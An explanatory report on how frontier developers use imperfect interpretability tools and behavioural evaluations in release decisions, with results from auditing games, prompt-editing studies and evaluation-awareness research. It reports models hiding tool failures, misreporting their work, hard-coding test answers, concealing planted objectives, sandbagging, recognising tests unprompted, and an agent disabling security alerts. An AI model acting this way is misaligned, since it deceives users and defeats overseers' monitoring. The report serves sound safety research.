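# Using Imperfect Interpretability and Evaluation Tools in AI Release Decisions

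## Release decisions and the tools that inform them

A sign-off decision is a recorded approval or refusal of an AI model's next step, which may be more training, use inside the company that built it, or release to the public. The people who sign off are responsible for the outcome. They rely partly on tests of the model's behavior, and sometimes on methods that examine what happens inside the model as it runs. Neither kind of tool is fully accurate or covers everything a model might do, so the people signing off have to decide how much weight to give each result.

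Formal procedures for release decisions are fairly new. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve companies that published safety frameworks after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. A safety framework is a company's description of how it will manage catastrophic risks from its most capable ("frontier") models. The frameworks differ, but *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI testing organisation METR, lists parts they share, including a timetable for evaluations (during training and before and after deployment) and conditions under which the company would halt development. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is a useful example because it has published who recommends and who decides.

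### What a company approves, and who signs

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. In the research stage, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments with restricted privileges. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. External deployment makes it available to people and organisations outside the company.

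During research, approval is mostly about whether to continue training. Much of the later training of a frontier model is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developers did not intend, can appear partway through. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company tracks signs of it from step to step to help it decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

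Internal use can carry risks even without a public launch, because employees may give a model a good deal of access to tools, computing power and the company's own infrastructure. OpenAI describes an internal agent (a model that acts through software tools) whose user had told it not to send Slack messages. The agent took the instruction to cover security notifications too and disabled the alerts.

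How strict each approval has to be depends on what the model can do. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in three areas of capability, which are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It may not release a High model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A Critical model opens a new route to severe harm and needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI was to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

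That last rule became relevant in September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework. The thresholds were still in use in November, when OpenAI organised part of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) around them.

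The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from several parts of OpenAI, is one of three bodies with separate roles under the 2025 framework. It reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, working mainly from two documents. The Capabilities Report gives the results of the capability tests. From it, the group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper study. The Safeguards Report describes how severe harm could come about, which protections are meant to prevent it, and how well they work. After reading it, the group can recommend release, ask for more testing of the protections, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. The group also considers what other developers have already released.

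OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or their designee, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The advisory group has no veto, and OpenAI states that leadership can decide without its participation. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The group's influence therefore depends heavily on how persuasive its evidence is, which is one reason the quality of the tools matters. In a later, less definite account, OpenAI wrote that the determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the group, which leaves open how many reach it.

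Developers put some of this in writing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, commits it to documenting why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might stop holding. Outsiders usually see the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, findings and release reasoning. For instance, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users and behaves differently when it recognises a test, along with results from two outside testers, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise its disclosures to protect safety or intellectual property. Not every developer publishes a system card, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi,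 Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes adoption of system cards and the similar model cards as uneven.

A system card can record unwelcome findings about a model that the company released anyway. A recent example is OpenAI's card for two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the card's main findings. Both models were more likely than their predecessor to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and the new Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. OpenAI's leaders had to judge whether this evidence was serious enough to stop a release. OpenAI says it did hold back an earlier model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

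### Evidence from behaviour

A behavioural evaluation measures a model's outputs and actions in chosen situations. Some evaluations test capability, which is what the model can do when someone tries hard to get it to. Others test what the model tends to do when nobody is pushing it towards harm.

The section on deceiving users in the GPT-6 Astra card includes a test called "Broken Search Tool". In a test of this kind, a tester might ask the model a question that calls for a web search, give it a search tool that does not work, and check whether it admits the failure or covers it up with an invented answer. If, hypothetically, the model covered up the failure in 30 of 1,000 attempts, its deception rate would be 3 percent.

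Someone must still decide whether 3 percent is acceptable. For capability tests, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, scores at which it will suspect that a model has reached High or Critical capability. Automated tests produce the scores, which can then be checked through slower work such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to break the safeguards. The final determination is still a judgement based on all the evidence. OpenAI treats any single measurement of capability as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to elicit the capability. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that the model had crossed it.

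Besides running fixed tests, OpenAI monitors how models behave in real work and uses AI "auditor" agents to search for failures by changing a task, observing the response and trying again. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a job and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. All of this evidence still comes from observable behaviour.

### Evidence from inside the model

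A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them, layer by layer, to produce its next word. The intermediate numbers are called activations. Two models can give the same honest-looking answer from quite different activations. Interpretability tools read or alter a model's internal computation to explain its behaviour. Five such tools recur in discussions of release decisions.

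- A probe is a small classifier. Its maker collects activations from examples with known labels, say honest and dishonest replies, and fits the classifier to tell them apart. After that, activations go in and a single score comes out, for instance a score for dishonesty.
- A sparse autoencoder takes in the activations at one point in the model and re-expresses them as a short list of active "features", each with a strength, from a dictionary that may hold many thousands. It learns the dictionary without labels, by rebuilding the original activations from as few features as it can. A person or another model then names each feature after looking at the texts that activate it.
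- A natural-language autoencoder takes in activations and puts out a passage of ordinary prose. One language model writes the description, and a second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations come close to the originals.
- An activation oracle is a language model that accepts another model's activations as input, together with a question in plain words such as "Is this model hiding something?" An answer in plain words comes out. Its makers train it on questions with known answers and rely on the skill carrying over to new ones.
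- Steering is an intervention. The experimenter picks a pattern in the activations and adds to it or suppresses it while the model runs, and what comes out is the model's changed behaviour. If deception stops when the experimenter suppresses a supposed deception pattern, that is some evidence that the pattern helped to cause it.

Interpretability tools have a smaller formal role in release decisions than behavioural tests do. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI mentions steering and interpretability as possible safeguards for controlling a model that might deceive or for stopping it from helping with harmful requests. But the methods it lists for checking that those safeguards work are behavioural: attempts to provoke bad behaviour, public contests to break the safeguards, and reports from earlier use.

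Interpretability may be coming into wider use during training. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would evaluate its models and safeguards from within the company. One of them, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals mainly to monitor and debug training runs. That makes their work more relevant to deciding whether to continue training than to deciding whether to release a model.

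### Four ways a tool can be imperfect

A hypothetical deception detector reads a model's activations while the model writes a reply. When the pattern resembles deception, the detector raises an alarm and attaches a sentence explaining what it detected. The developer tests it on 1,200 replies, of which she already knows 200 are deceptive and 1,000 are honest.

The tool raises an alarm on 160 of the 200 deceptive replies and misses the other 40. Its sensitivity, the probability of an alarm when the problem is present, is 80 percent. Machine-learning researchers often call this recall.

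It also raises an alarm on 50 of the 1,000 honest replies, so its false positive rate, the probability of an alarm when the problem is absent, is 5 percent. This rate and the share of deceptive replies caught both depend on how strong a pattern the developer requires before the alarm sounds, so either figure is not very informative without the other. If she lowers that threshold, the tool might catch 180 of the deceptive replies and wrongly flag 150 of the honest ones.

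Now suppose the tool reads activations only during ordinary conversation, not while the model is running code or operating other software. Its coverage, the share of the model's behaviours or internal computation that it examines, is incomplete. If half of the model's deception happens during software work, the tool catches 80 percent of the other half, or 40 percent of the whole. The trial on 1,200 replies would not reveal this if all the replies came from conversation. Coverage can also be incomplete inside the model, as when a tool reads only one layer out of many.

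The remaining flaw is that a tool can correctly flag a behaviour but explain it wrongly. Suppose the model hides a failed search, and the tool raises an alarm with the explanation "the model is trying to please the user". In fact the model hides the failure because, during training, replies without error messages earned higher scores, whoever was asking. Faithfulness is the degree to which a tool's explanation matches the real cause of the behaviour. If the developer relies on an unfaithful explanation, she might spend a month training the model out of flattery and leave the actual cause untouched. She could check the explanation first by steering, which here means suppressing the pattern that supposedly represents pleasing the user and seeing whether the model still hides failed searches.

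A tool can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A probe with excellent sensitivity may offer no explanation, while a tool that writes fluent explanations may be wrong about causes more often than a reader would expect from its prose. Whoever signs off on the release therefore first needs to know how well the available tools do on each measure. How people interpret the results matters too, because a manager who takes "no alarm" to mean "no deception" concludes far more than the imagined tool could support. The hardest question is whether results from tools like these should count towards approval at all, and if so, under what conditions.

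## How accurate interpretability tools are

The developer of the imaginary deception detector had 1,200 replies with known labels, so she could count its misses and false alarms. Developers of real models seldom have such labels for the questions that matter most to them. If a model hides a failed search, they can see that it did but usually do not know why, so they have nothing to check a tool's explanation against. Anthropic has used interpretability tools on such questions in the system cards for its Claude models, including whether a model had recognised a test without saying so. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody had an independent answer in those cases, which makes it hard to know how far to rely on the tools.

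A model's stated reasons for a choice can be wrong. Karvonen and colleagues describe a small model, Qwen3-8B, that had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and in its written reasoning it attributed this to the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. The show was as popular as before, so its place in the list must have been the main reason the model had picked it.

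Researchers can avoid the problem by planting a flaw in a model, so that they know the right answer in advance. They can also take a flaw that arose by itself and establish its cause through experiments like the one with the list. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, say that interpretation methods should succeed on problems with known answers before anyone applies them to open-ended ones. They add that researchers have often validated such methods on only a handful of very specific examples. The studies below are larger, though they do not obviously agree with one another.

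### Auditing games

In an auditing game, organisers train a flaw into a model, such as a habit of flattering users or a hidden political loyalty. They usually also train the model to deny the flaw, so that investigators cannot find it just by asking. They then give the model to investigators who do not know what the flaw is, and give some of them an extra tool. The tool's "uplift" is the difference between how often investigators with the tool and those without it identify the flaw correctly.

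Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a game of this kind with human teams. Their model had the hidden objective of getting high scores from the scoring system used in its training, and they had trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective. Sparse autoencoders were among the techniques that helped, since some of the features active in the model pointed towards the objective. The result was encouraging for interpretability, but four teams and one model are too few to give a success rate. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench* that organisers also can't rerun a game with people who already know the answer.

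Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator and a much larger set of target models. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, training four models for each behaviour, or 56 in all. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations of an assistant displaying it, and the other half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using a stronger method on half of them that explicitly penalised confessions. According to their own summary, before this step the document-trained models confessed on about 51 percent of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on about 9 percent. The stronger method reduced these rates to about 2 and 1 percent, respectively.

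The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target model in every set-up, and in 12 of them it also had one other tool. It investigated until it had written a fixed amount of text, then submitted ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The investigator made 16 attempts at every target model in each set-up.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts. The three best tools did not look inside the model at all. They worked by prompting it in unusual ways:

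- making it continue a piece of raw text with no chat format (58.0 percent);
- making it write the user's next message instead of its own (53.2 percent);
- making it begin its reply with words chosen for it (51.6 percent).

In all three cases, a second AI model wrote a large and varied batch of prompts and gave the agent the results. When the agent used the same techniques by itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

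The five interpretability tools gave mixed results that depended heavily on how the target had learned its flaw. On the easiest targets (trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession), they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models trained from conversations with the same weaker method, they made almost no difference. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by an average of 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 for conversation-trained ones. Activation oracles and a form of steering based on patterns that accompany confession helped most. Sparse autoencoders added little overall, as did the "logit lens", which translates activations from a middle layer directly into the words they would predict. Steering the model towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3 percent.

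Some tools helped much more with particular flaws than they did on average. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when specific legislation came up. On one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, but 15 with each of two of the prompting tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No interpretability tool helped the agent find this favouritism. But when made to write user messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

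Part of the shortfall came from the investigator agent. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code, and the sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent saw these features but kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. With honesty steering, by contrast, the model often admitted to faults it did not have, and the agent spent its time on false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues call the general pattern a "tool-to-agent gap", in which tools that produce accurate evidence when tested alone may still not help an investigator reach the right conclusion. This matters for sign-off decisions because the people approving a release will normally see an investigator's conclusion and not the tool's raw output.

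All 56 models had a planted flaw, and the agent was not penalized for its nine or ten wrong guesses, so these success rates measure sensitivity and provide very little information about false positives. The game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include harmless decoys, and the investigators could not reliably distinguish them from models that were concealing abilities.

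### Explaining flaws that nobody planted

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues reported a different kind of test, based on odd behaviour that nobody had intended. Their pipeline starts with several thousand prompts, mostly real conversations between people and chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each from the model being studied. An AI investigator reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30 percent of the time. It then edits the prompt in ten to fifteen ways, collects 30 new responses after each edit, and records how the rate of the behaviour changes. A final judging step removes investigations whose experiments do not support the explanation well.

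In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by the first input, rounds down, and adds the second, so the inputs 10 and 2 produce values from 2 to 11. Gemma wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made this mistake in 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on the names rather than the arithmetic.

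The researchers turn each experiment into a claim that an edit changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 points, and as false if it moved the rate by at most 15. They discard everything in between, so that chance variation among 30 responses is unlikely to put a claim in the wrong group. Even the false claims are hypotheses that the investigator thought worth testing. The researchers also remove claims whose causes are vague, whose edits did not replicate, or whose edits changed several things at once. This leaves 1,294 claims for Gemma and 1,497 for Qwen3-8B, the other main target model.

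A second agent, the predictor, reads the original transcript and one claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In the baseline condition it has no tools. In the other conditions it can make up to five calls to one tool, either an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. A call to either autoencoder covers up to 32 positions in the text, and the sparse autoencoder returns the 15 strongest features at each. If a tool's output explains the behaviour, the predictor should identify which edits matter better than it does in the baseline condition.

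The scores below are AUROCs for the Gemma claims. AUROC is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
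| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the three families of predictor did better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone, and Gemini did markedly worse with two of them. The tools also did not improve Opus's predictions on Qwen3-8B.

Karvonen and colleagues tried fairly hard to overturn their result. They varied the number of tool calls and the number of positions per call. These changes moved the Opus score by between −0.012 and +0.004 relative to the baseline, and every confidence interval included zero. They rewrote the instructions by hand, then had another model, Claude Fable 5, optimise the instructions and settings for each tool overnight. They also removed the filters on the claims and repeated the test on a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The lead author had led the development of activation oracles, and all three co-authors had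 worked on the natural-language autoencoder, so they were probably not looking for reasons to dismiss these tools.

The tools changed the predictor's yes-or-no answer in 8 to 16 percent of cases, depending on the tool and the type of claim, but the improvements and the new mistakes roughly cancelled out. One of the mistakes involved a user's question about the goals people set when streaming on Twitch. The user had not named a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The natural-language autoencoder produced descriptions about famous streamers (xqc is one), which led the predictor to answer that changing the default would make no difference. In fact, changing it stopped Gemma from filling in "xqc". Without the tool, the predictor had answered correctly, and its reasoning was that the name appeared only in that setting.

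The outputs nearly always mentioned both the thing being edited and the behaviour, but rarely said that one caused the other. For 479 Gemma claims whose edit did change the behaviour, an AI judge searched the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for an explicit statement of that causal link and found one for 3 claims (0.6 percent). The researchers did not calculate this figure for the other two tools. Looser hints appeared for 47 percent of the true claims and 30 percent of the false ones, so they carried some information. But adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved its score by just 0.001, which suggests that the predictor could already get most of that information from the transcript.

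Supporters often say these tools should be used to suggest hypotheses, which people then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for their five best guesses at the cause. For every behaviour, both models had the published cause among their first three guesses at least six times out of ten. Four cases are too few to settle the question, and the researchers accept that tools may help generate ideas in other settings, such as scanning large numbers of transcripts for anything unusual.

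The researchers also acknowledge that their main task is only a proxy for auditing, since anyone who can run the model could make the edit and see what happens. Developers most need interpretability for questions they can't check this way, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour. A tool might conceivably do better on those questions, but the researchers think that failure on checkable questions is a bad sign for uncheckable ones. This inference seems right, but they have not measured it.

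The study is also limited because the predictor had read-only access. It could not use steering, since altering the activations is close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. The study therefore did not evaluate steering or methods that trace a computation through the model's weights. The best achievable score is also unknown, because some edits may have effects that no one could predict without trying them. Both main targets are open models much smaller than the ones whose release causes the most concern.

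### Why planted flaws may be easier to read

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast with earlier auditing games to how planted flaws show up. If researchers train a model to hint at a secret word without ever saying it, an investigator can read the activations at the start of the model's reply and look for a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. The secret word stands out because nothing in the prompt accounts for it. In the randomNum case, the cause was two ordinary words in the prompt, surrounded by a lot of other code. A tool that lists what the model represents will list those words along with everything else, and the investigator still has to work out which items mattered.

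Independent evidence suggests that planted flaws leave unusually compact traces. Organisers normally plant them by fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on a specialised dataset. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that one can isolate a planted behaviour by taking the difference between the model's weights before and after fine-tuning and keeping only the strongest direction in that difference. A flaw that developed gradually over months of varied training might well be more spread out.

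Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a quirk in a model affects how easily interpretability tools can read it. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines whenever military matters came up. They installed each quirk with seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, which made it unlikely that differences in readability would come from the quirk's strength. The differences between methods were still large. Quirks worked into the model's ordinary later training, instead of added afterwards, were often among the hardest to read.

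They also trained "student" models on the replies of models that already had a quirk. An investigator using an activation oracle identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3 percent of the time in the students, possibly because the texts used to plant a quirk are stylistically odd and leave a recognisable trace in the model. The students saw only ordinary replies containing the quirk, so they would not have picked up that trace.

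Narrow training data is probably not the whole explanation, though, because diluting it did not consistently make quirks harder to find. When Szablewski and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the activation oracle did substantially worse in two of eight comparisons, substantially better in two, and about the same in four. Their models had only around a billion parameters, and a fondness for Italian food is very different from deception, so it would be unwise to apply the exact numbers to frontier models. Still, a tool's score in an auditing game evidently depends on choices by the organisers that are unrelated to the tool's quality.

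Their strongest results also mostly required comparing the model with a version that lacked the quirk. An organiser who has just planted a flaw has such a version, but a developer worried about a new frontier model often doesn't.

The two kinds of study also involve different tasks. In an auditing game, the investigator has to find out what is wrong with a model, starting with almost no information. In the prompt-editing study, the predictor already knows what the model did and has the whole transcript, so a tool has less to add. A tool could be good at drawing attention to a hidden loyalty and still be useless for explaining a coding error. The disagreement is also somewhat smaller than it first appears, because Sheshadri and colleagues found a clear average benefit from interpretability tools only on their easiest targets.

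For release decisions, the planted cases are probably the better guide when the concern is that someone has deliberately tampered with a model. For behaviour that emerged by accident in training, the evidence from natural flaws seems closer to the real situation, and it is considerably less favourable to the tools.

### How much of a model the tools cover

There is no accepted figure for the share of a large model's computation that current methods can explain, and it is unclear what such a figure should count. A sparse autoencoder might reconstruct a layer's activations fairly closely, but this would show only what is present at that layer, not how the model then uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it.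 It warns that the gap may widen as models grow, and lists incompleteness among the field's open problems.

In practice, a given test covers little. The sparse autoencoder tool that Sheshadri and colleagues built read a single layer of the target model while it processed 50 generic prompts. The tool kept the 50 strongest features at each position and discarded positions where those features did not seem to share a theme. It could easily miss a flaw that showed up only in another layer or on other kinds of prompts. In the prompt-editing study, five calls of 32 positions each covered at most 160 positions, in transcripts that were often more than a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Reading more positions might not have helped. When Karvonen and colleagues gave the predictor the natural-language autoencoder's description of every token in a set of shorter transcripts, its predictions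 did not improve.

Since coverage is partial, failing to find a mechanism does not show that it is absent. For the 479 Gemma claims, the researchers had shown by experiment that every edit changed the behaviour, but for 476 of them the descriptions did not explicitly state the link. Karvonen and colleagues could not tell whether the link was present in the activations in a form the tool did not bring out, or could not be recovered from activations at all. In the second case, researchers would need to examine the model's weights or trace the computation step by step.

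The predictor tended to treat missing evidence as evidence of no effect. When the natural-language autoencoder led it to change its answer, it moved towards predicting no effect more than 80 percent of the time, whether or not the edit had one. Its accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent on edits that had no effect and fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that had an effect.

Two cases show why it is risky to predict no effect whenever the tool's descriptions lack the relevant information. In the first, Gemma had recommended MiniLM, a model that cannot generate text, for building a chatbot. The predictor had to say whether Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt stressed that the chatbot must answer in natural language. The descriptions contained nothing about whether a model can generate text, so the predictor answered that the reminder would have no effect, which was correct. In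 the second, Gemma had to write an introduction for a tabloid story about an actor who "gave the crew more than expected", and it wrote about secret charity. The descriptions contained nothing about charity at the word "crew", so the predictor answered that changing "crew" to "fans" would have no effect, but the charity story disappeared. The descriptions lacked the relevant information in both cases, and only the experiment showed which prediction was right.

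## What a clean evaluation result does and does not show

A behavioural evaluation that finds nothing may have missed a fault, just as an interpretability tool may. Before Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute spent three working days testing whether an early version would sabotage AI safety research, and found no instance of sabotage. Anthropic published this result in the model's system card, along with the Institute's reasons for caution. The model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when confident it wouldn't be caught. It might have recognised that it was being tested. The Institute had also tried only a limited number of scenarios.

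### What 300 clean runs can rule out

Rarity is the easiest of these worries to quantify. Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, and a tester runs it n times, with each run independent. The probability that every run is clean is (1 − p)^n. After n clean runs, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5 percent. A model that fails more often than that would pass all n runs less than one time in twenty. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n for large n, because ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small.

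By this rule, 300 clean runs put the bound at about 1 percent. That may be good enough for a minor fault, but it is very weak evidence about a rare and serious one. A model that does something seriously harmful once in 100,000 uses has about a 0.3 percent chance of doing it at least once in 300 runs, so the test would almost certainly come back clean. Over 10 million uses, the same model would do it about 100 times. The tester would need about 300,000 clean runs to bring the bound down to one in 100,000.

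The bound also doesn't mean there is a 95 percent probability that the true rate is below 1 percent, because that probability depends partly on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

The calculation assumes that whoever scores the runs notices every failure. If the scorer notices only a share s of them, the bound becomes roughly 3/(n × s), so 300 apparently clean runs with a scorer who catches half of the failures support a bound of only 2 percent. Independence matters even more. A tester might get 300 runs by repeating ten scenarios thirty times each. If the model tends to behave the same way every time it meets a given scenario, the tester really has something closer to ten observations than 300, and ten clean observations only bound the rate at about 26 percent. (The 3/n shortcut is too rough for samples that small.)

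### When tests differ from use

More runs do not help if the test leaves out the situations in which the model fails. In Anthropic's automated audits, Opus 4.6 reliably refused direct requests for help making controlled drugs, but occasionally complied when equivalent requests used molecular formulas or looked like advanced exam questions. A tester who tried only direct requests could have collected thousands of clean runs without discovering this. Even small changes in wording can matter. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by the AI Security Institute on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, in which scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the prompt was phrased as a question.

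In a capability test, a clean result means that the model failed to do something dangerous, but it may have failed because the testers did not set it up to perform at its best. Performance can depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. On one of Anthropic's automated research tasks, Opus 4.6 scored more than twice as high with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one.

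A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The score alone cannot distinguish deliberate failure from inability, and the investigators in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game could not reliably do so either.

### Evaluation awareness

A model can sandbag, or put on good behaviour for a test, only if it can tell the test from ordinary use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) sorts the existing ways of measuring this ability into three groups. Testers can ask the model whether an interaction was an evaluation. They can count how often it mentions the possibility unprompted, usually by having another model search its written reasoning. They can also look in its activations for signs that it recognises an evaluation.

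The AI Security Institute both counted mentions and asked, and the results for three Claude models point in different directions.

| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being in an evaluation, unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Recognises a single test interaction when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picks the test out of a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |

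Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessors at recognising tests but mentioned them less, so counting mentions alone would have made it seem much less aware of them. The paired comparison is probably the most trustworthy of the three measures, because guessing would score 50 percent and a model can't improve its score by calling everything a test.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives a lower bound on how often it notices, because a model can notice a test without writing that down, and models that do not reason in writing hardly ever mention tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) treats the answer to a direct question as an upper bound, because a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot it unasked. The paper adds that this assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. For Opus 4.6 on the Institute's tasks, the two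 bounds are 2.3 and 45.5 percent, a range too wide to help much in deciding how far to trust the sabotage result.

Published rates of spoken awareness vary widely. Li and colleagues report that in 2025 Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about evaluations in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend). Anthropic reported that spoken awareness in Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. *The Evaluation Differential* notes that in 2026 Anthropic reported spoken awareness in roughly 9 percent of transcripts for Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation. The same year, Anthropic called the rate for its Sonnet 5 "significantly higher than in prior models". *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found rates below 5 percent in every condition for 11 of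 15 models. These figures come from different tests and don't form a trend. Results can differ between tests even for the same model. The Institute counted mentions in 2.3 percent of interactions with Opus 4.6, but Apollo saw high levels of spoken awareness in its own preliminary tests of that model. Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour, but it declined to give a formal assessment and said that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

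Recent models can tell evaluation transcripts from real-use transcripts fairly well when testers ask them directly. Li and colleagues showed 12 models 746 transcripts of both kinds and asked which was which. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. In 2025, Needham and colleagues had reported scores of up to 0.83 on an older set of transcripts.

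Activations might allow an estimate between the two bounds, since a developer can read them without relying on what the model says. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of part of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), reports internal signs that the model was considering whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts. Awareness appeared only in the activations in 6.5 percent of individual conversation turns, and the model put it into words in 1.1 percent. If the internal readings are right, unstated awareness was about six times as common as stated awareness.

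There is some reason to doubt such readings. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes for six open models from pairs of prompts, one telling the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At the best layer of every model, the probe separated benchmark questions from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to benchmark questions expressed no awareness of being tested, and the probe's score barely predicted which answers did (the correlation was below 0.19 at every layer). The probes may have detected recognition that the models did not express, or some other difference between benchmark questions and real users' prompts. The experiment could not settle which, because nobody knew on which prompts the models had recognised a test.

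Donnelly and colleagues tried to supply that missing answer by training an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its final reply whenever it took a prompt for a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. The sign seems to track the model's belief reasonably well. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5 percent of replies normally and 94 percent when the system prompt described the interaction as an evaluation. When the system prompt stated that the interaction was not an evaluation, the sign appeared in less than 1 percent of replies on every benchmark tried.

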